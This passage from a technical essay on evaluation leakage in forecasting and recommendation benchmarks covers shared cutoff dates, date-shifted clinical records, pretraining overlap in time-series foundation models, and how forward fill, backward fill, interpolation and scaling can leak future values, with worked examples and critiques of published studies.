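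Gusak and colleagues tested whether the choice of split changes conclusions. As a reference, they used a shared cutoff and predicted each later interaction in turn, the setup closest to live use. They trained 320 configurations of three models on eight datasets and compared the rankings under each split using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with the reference was 0.71 for leave-one-out and 0.83 for a shared cutoff with only each user's last item as the target. When they compared only the best configuration of each model, leave-one-out gave an order close to the reference.

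Leave-one-out therefore seems adequate for broad comparisons between models but less reliable for choosing settings. Leakage alone does not explain the difference between 0.71 and 0.83, because the two splits also test different users over different periods. The main conclusion of a 2026 study, *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, also held under both splits. The study's simple heuristic beat the trained recommenders on five of six datasets with a shared cutoff, much as it had with leave-one-out.

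### When per-entity cuts do no harm

Under the formula for A and B, the error cannot fall below E, however many entities reveal the shock, so the leak removes at most a share L/(L + E) of the error. If common shocks account for 2% of the variance that a forecaster cannot predict, per-entity cutoffs can reduce the error by at most 2%.

Entities are independent enough to have separate cutoff dates when no outside factor affects several of them at once and none of them affects another. Engines that run to failure on separate test stands, with time counted in cycles since new, may have no common calendar. Hourly vital signs of patients in different wards probably have few common shocks, although a new monitor or a change in treatment policy would create one. Sales, prices, traffic, electricity demand and disease counts nearly always have common shocks.

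A builder can estimate L from data before the earliest cut by fitting a model and averaging its forecast errors across entities for each date. If the n entities were independent, the variance of those averages would be about E/n, so any excess is an estimate of L. For example, if 100 entities have an error variance of 1 and the date averages have a variance of 0.05, L is about 0.04 and the leak could improve the score by up to 4%.

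An estimate of L depends on the period used to compute it. In the S&P 500 experiment, the average gain from the leak came entirely from the months around the crash, so an estimate from the calm years before would have missed it. A shared cutoff is safer if the test period might contain a similar event.

### Choosing a shared cutoff

A shared cutoff has to apply to every entity in training, including those that are not in the test set. For entities A and B, the choice of date has these consequences, in years of data:

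| Cutoff at the end of | A, training | A, test | B, training | B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

No date keeps the four training years and one test year that the 80% cuts gave each entity. An early cutoff leaves little training data for entities that started late, while a late one removes from the test set those that ended early. In practice, the procedure is:

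1. Record the first and last date of every entity, and count for each candidate cutoff how many entities have enough history before it and enough data after it.
2. Choose the date from these counts and from the period of interest, without looking at any model's score.
3. Remove from training every value that became available after the cutoff, whichever entity it belongs to.
4. Decide which entities to test using only their data up to the cutoff, for instance by requiring w earlier observations.
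5. End the test period on one date for all entities, and report how many of them have data for all of it.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because builders like to remove sparse series first. Kolesnikov, Lashinin and colleagues (2021), in *Next Period Recommendation Reality Check*, built a benchmark from bank customers' transactions, with shared cutoffs and monthly test periods. They first removed users with less than one transaction a month, which, with a similar filter on merchants, reduced 50,000 users to 9,396. The rule appears to have covered the whole dataset. If so, whether a customer was included depended on what they did in the test months. The model's inputs contain nothing from the future, but the test set would leave out everyone who stopped using their card, and a bank could not have known in advance who they would be.

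Dropping entities that lack a full test period causes a similar bias. Any real forecast would have included a shop that closes in the second test month, so it is usually better to score the shop for as long as it has data than to remove it.

A cutoff date can leave many entities without test data. When Gusak and colleagues set the cutoff so that the last 10% of interactions came after it, only 10% to 44% of users had any test data, depending on the dataset, whereas leave-one-out kept all of them. The test period ranged from 8 days for a music service to 1,100 days for one of the film datasets. A later cutoff shortens the test period but loses more users. On a dataset of beauty products, holding out the last 20% of interactions left 10,200 users and a test period of 138 days, while holding out the last 2.5% left 1,910 users and 19 days.

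A shared cutoff can leave more training data than a leave-one-out split, which holds out two items from each user, one for testing and one for validation. In the four datasets with short user histories, leave-one-out left about 75% of interactions for training, less than any of the shared cutoffs Gusak and colleagues tried.

Test lengths also become unequal, which changes what the average error means. With a cutoff at the end of 2021, A has one test year and B has three. If the squared error is 4 for A and 1 for B, the average over all test years is 1.75, while the average of the two entities' errors is 2.5. The first average gives each test year equal weight, and the second gives each entity equal weight. Ending every test after one year makes the two averages equal but discards B's last two years.

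A fixed date also falls at an arbitrary point in each entity's series, so the first value after it may not be typical. Most users of a music service are between sessions at any given time. In that dataset, the median gap before a user's first item after the cutoff was four days, compared with 14 seconds between items overall. Gusak and colleagues advise against testing on that first item alone. A panel of shops with a cutoff on a public holiday would have a similar problem.

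If a benchmark needs every entity's own last 20% for testing, it can instead refit the model for each cutoff date, training only on data up to that date. In the example, one model trains on all data through the end of 2021 and forecasts A, and another trains on all data through the end of 2023 and forecasts B. Thousands of different cutoffs would take a lot of compute, but rounding each one back to the start of its quarter reduces the number of fits to a handful. *RecNextEval* (2026), a tool for evaluating recommenders, similarly releases data to the model one period at a time along a common timeline, so users who first appear in a later period are new to the model, as they would be to a live system.

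### Dates shifted for privacy

A shared cutoff needs real dates, and some medical databases remove them. In MIMIC-IV, the curators shifted each patient's dates into the 22nd century by a single random offset. The intervals within one patient's record remain correct, but the order of different patients is lost. For example, a 2011 admission may be dated 2180 and a 2019 admission 2131.

Splitting these admissions at a recorded date of 2150 looks like a time split, but it divides patients nearly at random, and both sides contain admissions from every real year. The split is a valid test on new patients from the same period, but it doesn't measure how the model would do in later years.

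MIMIC-IV also includes the information needed to recover approximate dates. Each patient has a reference year on the shifted calendar and a three-year band that contains the actual year. If the reference year is 2153 and the band is 2014 to 2016, an admission recorded in 2153 took place between 2014 and 2016, and one recorded in 2155 took place between 2016 and 2018. With a cutoff at the end of 2016, the first can go into training. The second could fall on either side, so it is safer to drop it. Only admissions whose earliest possible year is 2017 or later belong in the test set. This discards some data near the cutoff and makes the cutoff date less exact, but it keeps later admissions out of training.

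Where a database provides no such bands, nobody outside the institution can set a shared cutoff. Researchers can either hold out whole patients and describe the score as one for new patients in the same period, or cut each patient's record at its own point and state that the training data may cover the test period. Both options still allow a check for look-ahead, because the date shift preserves the order of events within each patient's record. If the hospital can run the test on the unshifted records, it can use a shared cutoff.

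### Overlap with a pretrained model's training data

A shared cutoff does not control what data a pretrained model has already seen. To measure the overlap between pretraining and test data, Meyer and colleagues recorded which datasets the developers of 22 published time-series foundation models had used for pretraining, for fine-tuning or only for testing. Of the 401 datasets they found, all but 6% had been used to train at least one model. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on the Australian Electricity Demand dataset, while the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used it as an unseen test set, so it cannot be used to compare the four models fairly.

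Dataset names don't reliably show whether datasets overlap. The same electricity readings appear as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Two collections each have a 2015 ride-hailing dataset that cites the same source, but one contains Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. Low error doesn't prove overlap either. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, it often means only that a series is smooth or that the model generalises well.

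It is less clear how much overlap improves scores. Meyer and colleagues report an experiment by Aksu and colleagues (2024) with two versions of the Moirai model, one of which had 0.1% of the test data in its pretraining data. On five-minute traffic readings from Seattle at a medium horizon, the largest model had an average percentage error of 33% with the overlap and 85% without. The smallest model had errors of 75% and 77%. We would expect this pattern if larger models memorise more. However, the two versions also differed in the rest of their training data. The published table also repeats several values across two datasets, so the overall averages calculated from it are unreliable.

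In *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), anyone submitting a pretrained model must declare which of the 100 tasks use datasets the model was trained on. The benchmark then replaces the model's results on those tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model whose training data doesn't overlap with the benchmark. This replaced the results on 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5, and 8% each for Toto and FlowState.

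Shchur and colleagues explain why dropping the affected tasks fails in a benchmark that keeps accepting models. Dropping them only for the model concerned would mean scoring models on different tasks, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark as more models were submitted. Replacing the model's scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's keeps the tasks the same. It also gives developers a reason not to train on them, because a model that is better than Chronos-Bolt would score worse after the replacement.

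The method also means that a model worse than Chronos-Bolt gains from declaring an overlap. In a test of how much the method matters, leaving out Moirai-2.0 and dropping the ten tasks that any other model had declared did not change the ranking.

The bigger weakness is that the method depends on honest and well-informed declarations, which the authors accept as the only practical option for a public benchmark. It also counts overlap only within the same dataset at the same frequency, so a model trained on hourly readings can still be tested on the daily version. Meyer and colleagues object to this, and they seem right, since a daily total is the sum of 24 hourly values the model may have trained on. Declarations by dataset would also miss the Madrid leak, where the model trained on bus and train data but never on metro data.

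### Testing after training ends

Meyer and colleagues propose that every test value come after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. This prevents overlap in both datasets and time without restricting what developers may train on, but the test period has to move later whenever a newer model is added.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, on data from 1 January 2026 onwards, after the release of every model. The seven groups of data covered Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates. Pretrained models ranked first in five groups. On electricity, the simple Theta method from 2000 ranked first, though several pretrained models were statistically level with it. On exchange rates, no method did measurably better than repeating past values.

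Pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best one's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. That model, TimesFM, was trained mostly on Wikipedia page views. The TimesFM models outranked the Chronos models by 0.53 places on Wikipedia and by 0.09 places elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the models on the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the gap, although TimesFM's design could suit this kind of data. They conclude that a later test period prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the subject can still be familiar from training.

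This kind of familiarity passes the admissibility test, as does having the same county on both sides of a time split. It is a problem only if someone uses the score to predict how well the model will do in a field it has never trained on.

A later test period can limit how far ahead a benchmark can test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could test only 8 months ahead on monthly data, where the usual horizon is 18, because no more months had passed. A later test period also falls short of a live test. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts for the Nordic power grid, acknowledges this about its own results. Its test hours came after the models' release, but the forecasts were produced when the outcomes were already known. That leaves room for choosing settings after seeing the results, and for using data that someone has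 since revised. The study therefore also keeps a log in which a scheduled job issues each 96-hour forecast a few hours after its origin, while most of the outcomes are still in the future.

The *TS-Arena* (2025) platform enforces this for everyone. At set times each day, it publishes the latest history for a group of energy series and accepts forecasts for the next one to three days. Submissions close before the platform records the next value, so the submission window is at most 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the data. The platform also stores every version of the data, so researchers can later check what a model could have used. The guarantee depends on when values become public, though. TS-Arena includes day-ahead electricity prices, which an auction sets the day before delivery. Because these prices are public well before the hours they describe, the rule works for them only if the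 platform records each price as soon as it comes out.

Live tests on energy data give results within days, but the wait grows with the forecast horizon and the time between observations. A live version of the county income task, which has four test years, would take four years plus the months the statistical office needs to publish the last figures. Shchur and colleagues regard live tests as a complement to fixed benchmarks, because someone developing a model cannot wait months to learn whether a change helped.

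## Filling missing values without using later ones

A correct cutoff determines which rows a model trains on, but not how the missing values in those rows were filled. Most panels have gaps, for example because a sensor drops out or a shop forgets to report, and many forecasting models need a number in every cell. Benchmark builders often fill the gaps across the whole table before they cut any windows, so a missing value can be filled with one from a later time.

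### What each fill copies

Forward fill, also called last observation carried forward, replaces a missing value with the last earlier observation. Backward fill uses the next later observation. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the observations on either side of the gap. Suppose a nurse records a patient's heart rate as 80 beats per minute at 10:00 and 110 at 13:00, with nothing in between:

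| Time | Measured | Forward fill | Linear interpolation | Backward fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 11:00 | missing | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| 12:00 | missing | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| 13:00 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In the window with inputs from 10:00 to 12:00, the target is the 13:00 value, 110. A backward fill copies this target into the last two inputs. Interpolation sets them to 90 and 100, which makes the leak harder to see because 110 is not among the inputs, but a model that extends the straight line from 80 through 90 and 100 still predicts exactly 110. The persistence forecast, which repeats the last input, is off by 30 after a forward fill, by 10 after interpolation and by 0 after a backward fill.

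The same 90 and 100 leak nothing in a window that ends at 13:00 or later, because both readings exist by then. Interpolation is safe only when both readings it uses lie at or before the forecast origin, and backward fill is safe only when the copied value does. A builder can therefore interpolate inside each window after cutting it. The 11:00 cell would then hold 80 in windows that end at 11:00 or 12:00 and 90 in windows that end later, so one filled table cannot serve every window. Forward fill puts 80 there for every origin, which is the practical reason to prefer it.

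A method's name does not always reliably indicate what a study did. In *Predicting Episodes of Hypovigilance in Intensive Care Units*, Giguère, Niaussat and colleagues (2025) say that backward filling uses preceding values and forward filling uses future ones, the reverse of the usual meaning. They report filling each gap with the preceding value if one existed and a later value otherwise. Stating which observation fills the gap avoids this ambiguity.

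### How much the leak lowers the error

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent step with mean zero and variance s². Suppose each value is missing with probability p, independently of everything else, the forecast is one-step persistence, and the score counts only observed targets.

Let K be the number of consecutive missing values that end at the origin. K equals k with probability pᵏ(1 − p) and has mean p/(1 − p). Forward fill uses the value from K steps before the origin as the last input, so the forecast error is the sum of K + 1 steps and has variance (K + 1)s². Averaging over K gives an MSE of s²(1 + p/(1 − p)) = s²/(1 − p).

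The value at the origin is observed with probability 1 − p, and the error is then a single step with variance s². With probability p it is missing, and backward fill replaces it with the next observation. That observation is the target, because only observed targets are scored, so the error is zero. The MSE with backward fill is therefore (1 − p)s².

The MSE after a backward fill is (1 − p)² times the MSE after a forward fill, so the leak lowers the RMSE by the fraction p. With a fifth of the values missing, the MSE is 1.25s² after a forward fill and 0.8s² after a backward fill, and the RMSE is 20% lower. The backward-fill MSE is also below s², the smallest that any forecaster could achieve with a complete record, so the gaps make the benchmark look easier than it would be without them.

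Interpolation falls between forward fill and backward fill. If the K values just before the target are missing, the last input is already K/(K + 1) of the way from the last observed value to the target. A forecast that repeats this input has an error variance of s²/(K + 1). The average over K is s²(1 − p)ln(1/(1 − p))/p, or 0.89s² at p = 0.2, which puts the RMSE about 15% below that of forward fill. A model that recognises the filled cells and continues the line makes no error after a gap, so its MSE falls to 0.8s², the same as with backward fill.

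The effect shrinks as the forecast horizon grows. For a forecast h steps ahead, the MSE is s²(h + p/(1 − p)) with forward fill and s²(h − p(1 − pʰ)/(1 − p)) with backward fill. At p = 0.2, the RMSE is lower with backward fill than with forward fill by 20% for h = 1, 4% for h = 6 and 1% for h = 24.

Regular sparse sampling has the opposite effect. If a laboratory measures something every 12 hours and the benchmark uses an hourly grid, every observed value comes directly after a gap. For one-step forecasts scored on observed values, backward fill always copies the target into the last input, so the MSE is zero, compared with 12s² for forward fill. The share of missing cells alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. For one-step forecasts, the share of scored targets that directly follow a gap is more informative.

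### Filled values as targets

A filled cell can also end up as the value to predict. Suppose the builder fills the random walk forward and scores every row. Where the target is missing, the fill gives it the last observed value, and the persistence forecast is that same value, so the error is exactly zero. A share p of the targets therefore contributes nothing, while the observed ones still average s²/(1 − p). The overall MSE is s². The table gives the MSE of the persistence forecast under each fill, in multiples of s², at p = 0.2:

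| Fill | Observed targets only | All targets, including filled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Backward | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Scoring filled targets lowers the RMSE of the forward-filled benchmark by 11%, and by 37% if 60% of the values are missing. This score is wrong because some of the targets are outputs of the filling rule, and a model that repeats the last value predicts a forward fill perfectly. A check for look-ahead would not detect the error, since no future value entered any input.

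If most of the training targets in a sparse series were filled in by copying the last observed value, the model learns that series stay flat, and its forecasts stay too close to the last value when a patient is getting worse.

The remedy is to keep an unfilled copy of the target column and leave its missing entries out of both the training loss and the score. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTFT*, a forecasting model for vital signs and laboratory results in intensive care, fill only the inputs and compute forecast errors only where a measured target exists. This leaves less data, and it gives more weight in the average error to patients who worry staff, because staff tend to measure them more often.

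### How a forward fill can still leak

Forward fill copies the value from the previous row, which is the previous observation only if the table is in the right order. Suppose the sales table of the two shops lists all of shop A's days and then all of shop B's, and B's first value, for 1 May, is missing. A forward fill down the whole column copies A's 8 May sales of 29 into that cell. This makes a test value from one shop a training input for another, and the value is well below B's usual sales of 50 or more. If the file lists the newest day first, as many exports do, a forward fill puts the 4 May value into B's gap on 3 May, as a backward fill would in a table sorted from oldest to newest.

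According to its documentation, the *TimeSeriesDataFrame.fill_missing_values* function in AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library, assumes that rows are sorted by entity and then by time. If they aren't, it logs a warning and may give incorrect results.

A laboratory result can leak even in a sorted table if its timestamp is when the blood was drawn rather than when the result was reported. If a nurse draws the sample at 10:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 14:00, a forward fill from 10:00 puts the result in the hourly windows with origins from 10:00 to 13:00, before it was available. The fill should start when the result became available. If results arrive out of order, the input should be the result from the most recently drawn sample among those already reported.

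Xu and colleagues forward-fill only from observations available at or before each grid time, which is the right rule. They also say that each record has a measurement timestamp. If that is the time of sampling, the fill could still use some results before the laboratory had reported them.

Rounding times to a grid can also leak later values. If a reading taken at 10:40 goes into the row labelled 10:00, a forecast made at 10:00 uses a value from 40 minutes later. Labelling each row with the end of its interval prevents this.

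Gaps at the start of a series are the last common route for leakage, because forward fill has no earlier value to copy there and builders add a backward fill. *Artificial intelligence algorithm to predict the requirement of neonatal endotracheal intubation* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a newborn will need a breathing tube within three hours. The researchers used backward fill for gaps in the first three hours after admission, because so short a period left little to interpolate between, and interpolated later gaps. Of the 98 babies who needed a tube, 46 needed it within those first three hours, so the backward fill covers nearly half of the positive cases. The fill is harmless when the copied reading lies inside the input window, but when the reading came after the forecast origin, the model's input includes information about the baby's later condition.

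A study can also copy values backward despite ruling it out. Wei and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Environmental and Polygenic Predictors of Substance Use Initiation in Youth*, followed 11,868 American children and modelled when they first used alcohol, nicotine or cannabis. Under a heading about preventing time leakage, they state that they filled values forward within each child and never backward. But another step gives every child a row at month 0 and, if the first visit came later, copies the earliest observation back to that row. Month 0 is the date of the baseline interview, so this probably affected few children. The step is easy to overlook as imputation because its purpose is to give all the children a common starting point.

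### What common libraries do by default

A library's developers often choose which of these fills is used. The table shows what four tools return for the series "missing, 49, missing, 55, missing". pandas is the standard Python library for data tables, AutoGluon trains forecasting models, and TemporAI is a toolkit for medical time series. *How to Handle Missing Data* is a user guide for Yohou, a forecasting library.

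| Tool and method | Result |
|---|---|
| pandas, `interpolate` with default settings | missing, 49, 52, 55, 55 |
| AutoGluon, default method `auto` | 49, 49, 49, 55, 55 |
| Yohou, optional method `fill_both` | 49, 49, 49, 55, 55 |
| TemporAI, backward-fill imputer | 49, 49, 55, 55, 55 |

pandas, AutoGluon, Yohou and TemporAI all fill the last gap from earlier values. pandas uses a later value to fill the middle gap, AutoGluon and Yohou use one to fill the first gap, and TemporAI uses later values to fill both the first and middle gaps.

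The automatic fill in the forecasting library Darts uses the pandas interpolation function. By default, that function also ignores the index and treats all rows as equally spaced. In a table that stores shop and date in the index, it would therefore interpolate between the last value of one shop and the first value of the next.

Documentation does not always warn about this leakage. One version of the AutoGluon documentation notes that backward filling may leak information, but only beside the separate backward-fill option, although the default method also fills backward. The Yohou guide recommends linear interpolation for smooth series such as temperatures and prices, and puts it at the start of the forecasting pipeline without mentioning the forecast origin. Its seasonal imputer fills gaps using values from the same position in adjacent cycles. If these include the following cycle, then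 in a series with a weekly cycle it fills a gap on a Monday using the next Monday's value.

These are general-purpose tools, and using later values is fine when you draw a chart or study a finished record. In forecasting, a fill should use only earlier values. AWS follows this rule in part of its forecasting service, where the mean, median, minimum and maximum fills all use the 64 most recent entries before the gap.

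Published studies often don't make clear how they handled missing values. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 clinical studies that combined several kinds of data over time. Of these, 34 either removed samples with missing values or did not explain how they handled the gaps. Six used linear interpolation and five used forward fill. Interpolation isn't necessarily a leak in those six, because a model that classifies a finished record makes its prediction after the last observation. In a forecasting study, interpolation needs to be explicitly limited to values up to the forecast origin.

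### The MIMIC-III and eICU forecasting benchmark

*Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (Islam, Hanif and Kim, September 2026) combines a careful time split with a leaky fill. The benchmark compares five forecasting models on intensive-care records from 8,000 admissions in MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the MIMIC data, and 15,000 in eICU, a collection from more than 200 American hospitals. The neural models take ten hourly values of heart rate, breathing rate, two blood pressures and oxygen saturation, and predict all five for the next hour.

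Each admission is split separately, with the first 70% of the stay used for training, the next 15% for validation and the last 15% for testing. According to the paper, this chronological split prevents leakage. All preprocessing parameters, such as the minimum and maximum used for scaling, are estimated from the training part alone.

Their pipeline fills gaps before it splits the data. It forward-fills gaps of up to two hours, and for gaps of two to six hours it interpolates between the last observed value and the next available one. The rule about training-only parameters doesn't prevent this leak, because interpolation estimates no parameters and its second endpoint is a later value from the same patient.

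If a patient's hourly series has readings at 10:00 and 14:00 but none in between, linear interpolation fills the gap with values on a straight line between the two. A window that ends at 13:00 then contains three filled values computed partly from the 14:00 reading, which is its target. The same leak occurs at such gaps in the training, validation and test sets, so a model can learn to extend straight lines during training and score better on the test set as a result.

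Filling a gap that spans a cut between sets can also leak validation readings into training, or test readings into validation. In a 60-hour stay, the cuts fall at hours 42 and 51. If the readings for hours 41 to 43 are missing, the filled value for hour 41 is a training value computed partly from a validation reading. This contamination affects far fewer rows than the look-ahead does, because each cut can fall in only one gap per vital sign.

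The method as described also pairs every window with the next hour's value and averages the error over all test hours, with no mention of excluding filled hours. If the score includes them, some targets repeat the last reading and others lie on a straight line, and both are easier to predict than a real measurement.

The best model, an LSTM (a neural network with a memory that carries information from hour to hour), had an RMSE of 0.082 on MIMIC-III with every variable scaled from 0 to 1. The other models' RMSEs ranged from 0.094 for a GRU, a simpler related network, to 0.251 for ARIMA, a classical statistical model. Islam and colleagues do not report how much of the LSTM's accuracy comes from the interpolation, and none of their extra experiments isolates it.

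One of those experiments replaced the missing values with zeros, which raised the LSTM's RMSE from 0.082 to 0.112. The paper presents this as evidence for forward fill, but the original pipeline also interpolates. Zeros are a poor substitute for a missing heart rate, so the 0.030 difference combines the benefit of a sensible fill with any gain from the leak. A second experiment hid an extra 10%, 20% or 30% of the values at random and filled them forward, and at 30% the LSTM's RMSE was 0.126. Because these extra gaps were filled forward, the experiment measures the effect of losing data, not the gain from later values.

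The second experiment also gives a reason not to correct the 0.082 with the random-walk formula. On a random walk, hiding another 30% of the values raises the RMSE of a forward-filled persistence forecast by 20%. The five models' errors rose by between 41% and 54%, so vital signs in this pipeline do not behave like a random walk.

Under the formula, a small number of gaps could still matter. Suppose one observed target in 20 comes after four missing hours, and the rest come directly after a reading. For a random walk filled forward, the MSE is 0.95 × s² + 0.05 × 5s², or 1.2s². If interpolation lets a model predict the targets after gaps exactly, the MSE falls to 0.95s², and the RMSE is 11% lower. The effect is large because the first value after a long gap is the hardest to forecast.

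The ranking of the models may well stay the same, since all five use the same filled data and the classical models can also continue a line. But flexible networks can more easily treat a perfectly straight run differently from ordinary fluctuation, so some of their lead could come from the interpolation. The benchmark has no persistence forecast, which would have given a rough idea of how easy the filled data are to predict. Rerunning all the models with forward fill instead of interpolation, and scoring only measured values, would show whether the ranking holds.

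### Studies that fill only from the past

A month after that benchmark appeared, Xu and colleagues published a forecasting study of similar patients with a stricter rule. They fill forward within each admission and never let a later measurement into the inputs. They use medians from the MIMIC-IV training set to fill gaps with no earlier reading and variables that another hospital's database lacks. They also take the scaling constants from that training set, and they apply the medians and constants unchanged to the test patients and two outside groups. Their errors are in clinical units and cover horizons of 2 and 24 hours, so they can't be compared with the 0.082.

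In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) also used only current and past values to develop and test models that predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours for patients on ordinary wards. They carried most measurements forward without a limit, but stopped after 24 hours for lactate and blood gases, which change quickly. They filled the remaining gaps with medians from the hospital where they developed the models, including when they tested them at a second hospital.

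Christiadi, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests*, filled gaps in their test data only from each patient's most recent entry, because clinicians must also rely on earlier results when a new one is unavailable. They made one exception, for glucose in the data from a second region, where so many values were missing that they used both previous and future entries. Glucose is not among the six variables in their reduced models, so the exception cannot have improved those results, but it could have affected a model that uses all the variables.

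### A safe procedure

The following order of steps keeps later values out of the inputs and filled values out of the targets:

1. Give each value the time at which it became available, group the rows by entity, and sort each group by time.
2. Keep an unfilled copy of the target column, and leave its missing entries out of the training loss and the score.
3. For each input variable, record whether the cell holds a real measurement (the missingness mask) and how long ago the last measurement was.
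4. Fill forward within each entity, up to a time limit.
5. Fill what remains, including gaps at the start of a series, with a value computed from the training period, such as the median, or leave it missing if the model accepts missing inputs.

Here is the result for the heart-rate patient, with three more missing hours at the end, a limit of two hours and a training median of 85:

| Time | Measured | Filled input | Mask | Hours since last measurement |
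|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | missing | 85 | 0 | −1 (none yet) |
| 10:00 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 11:00 | missing | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 12:00 | missing | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| 13:00 | 110 | 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 14:00 | missing | 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 15:00 | missing | 110 | 0 | 2 |
| 16:00 | missing | 85 | 0 | 3 |

No entry in the table depends on a row below it. The median of 85 depends on other patients' data, so it must be computed from data before the cutoff. Imputers that learn parameters, such as those that search for similar windows, must also be fitted only on data from before the cutoff.

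How long a value can reasonably be carried forward depends on the variable. A heart rate from yesterday is a poor guide to the current one, while a patient's height from last year is still good. Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025) chose a rule for each variable in *RMS*, a system that predicts respiratory failure from Swiss intensive-care data. Some values carry forward indefinitely, some fill only the five-minute step in which staff recorded them, and others have a limit that clinicians set. Where medical knowledge suggested no limit, the researchers used the interquartile range of the intervals between measurements (the width of the middle half) plus twice the median interval, both estimated from the training set. If the median is six hours and the interquartile range is two hours, the value carries forward for up to 14 hours.

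Software may define the limit differently. Yohou, for instance, caps the number of consecutive missing values it fills. This works as a time limit only when the rows are evenly spaced, so the builder needs to put the data on a regular grid first.

**The mask and the elapsed time.** After a forward fill, a five-hour-old reading looks the same as a new one. This matters for any series that tends to return to its usual level. If a fraction φ of the distance from the mean remains after each hour, the best estimate after k missing hours is the mean plus φᵏ times the last observed distance. With a mean of 85, a last reading of 110 and φ = 0.8, the estimate after three hours is about 98, whereas forward fill leaves it at 110. A model can learn this correction only if it can get k from its inputs.

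GRU-D, a recurrent network that Pan and colleagues found in two of the studies they reviewed, takes the mask and the time since the last observation as inputs and learns how quickly the influence of an old value should fade. Hüser and colleagues give their model the same two columns and leave a cell empty where no clinically plausible estimate exists, since their decision trees can handle empty cells.

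The mask itself is also informative, because staff measure more often when they are concerned. But measurement habits vary between hospitals, so a model that relies on the mask may do worse elsewhere. Hüser and colleagues found that adding medication variables, which also reflect local practice, improved their model only slightly in Switzerland and made it transfer poorly to a hospital in Amsterdam.

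A mask that marks filled values does not remove the leak from a fill that uses later values, and it can make the leak worse. In the random-walk example with interpolation, the model can use the mask to identify exactly when to continue the line, which lowers the MSE from 0.89s² to 0.8s². The time until the next measurement also leaks future information, because it is unknown at the forecast origin.

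Filling gaps at the start of a series with a training median ignores everything about the patient, but it may barely affect the error. Xu and colleagues checked this with a model of breathing rate on 174 patients. When they replaced the variables that the outside databases lack with training medians or means, about 1% of the input cells were affected and the error changed by about a millionth of a breath per minute. Removing the three most frequent inputs altered 45% of the cells, again with no clear change in the error. The patients' breathing-rate history stayed intact throughout, so the test shows only that this model barely needed its other inputs.

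If the missing variable is the target, a window whose origin comes before the first measurement has no history to forecast from. The builder can leave such windows out without selecting entities by their future, because the decision uses only what was known at the origin.

### What the past-only rule costs

Forward fill ignores trends and understates how much a series varies. Models fitted only to past data can avoid this without leaking future values. Christiadi and colleagues compared the last observed value at each prediction time with estimates from two such models, which fit a straight line or a curve to the patient's history. They found no significant difference in how well the resulting forecasts predicted kidney failure or death. They used blood test results that change slowly, so the study doesn't show that forward fill is enough for faster signals such as heart rate.

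A stronger objection is that the rule wastes information in the training data. In *Time-Series Imputation with Wasserstein Interpolation for Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff*, Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) consider an investor who fills in missing stock returns before training a model that chooses a portfolio. Using the full dataset introduces look-ahead bias, while using only the training data avoids it but makes the estimates noisier. They combine several estimates, each using a different amount of later information, to balance the two errors.

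*Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* (2022) extends this approach. It finds that when values are missing at random, the best balance between look-ahead bias and variance allows little look-ahead, because the bias grows much faster than the variance.

Their argument has some merit for training a better model, especially when the history is short and many values are missing, but it does not justify using later values in the test inputs. A forecaster at 12:00 cannot use an estimate of the 12:00 heart rate that depends on the 13:00 reading, however precise it is. Someone who fills training gaps this way can still evaluate the model fairly if the fill uses nothing from after the cutoff and every test window contains only what was available at its origin.

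## Fitting imputers, scalers and smoothers on past data only

Forward fill only copies an earlier value, but most other preparation steps use constants estimated from data. A scaler needs a minimum and a maximum, a median fill needs the median, and a model-based imputer can have thousands of parameters. If the builder estimates these from the whole table, every training value the step computes depends on the test period, even though no test row is in the training set. Apicella and colleagues write such a step as f(D, Q), where D is the data and Q the parameters, and trace the leak to the data used to estimate Q. Under the admissibility test, a scaled value becomes available only when all the data used to estimate its constants is available, which here is at the end of the test period.

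### Scaling

Suppose a series rises steadily from 1 to 10 and the training cutoff falls after the 8. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, so the last training value becomes 1 if the scaler is fitted on the training data, but 7/9, or 0.78, if it is fitted on the full series. In the second case, anyone who sees only the scaled training data can tell that the series will later exceed its training maximum by two sevenths of the training range.

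Subtracting the mean of the whole series leaks in another way, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero. Here the mean is 5.5 and the eight training deviations sum to −8, so the two test deviations must sum to +8, which reveals the average of the test values.

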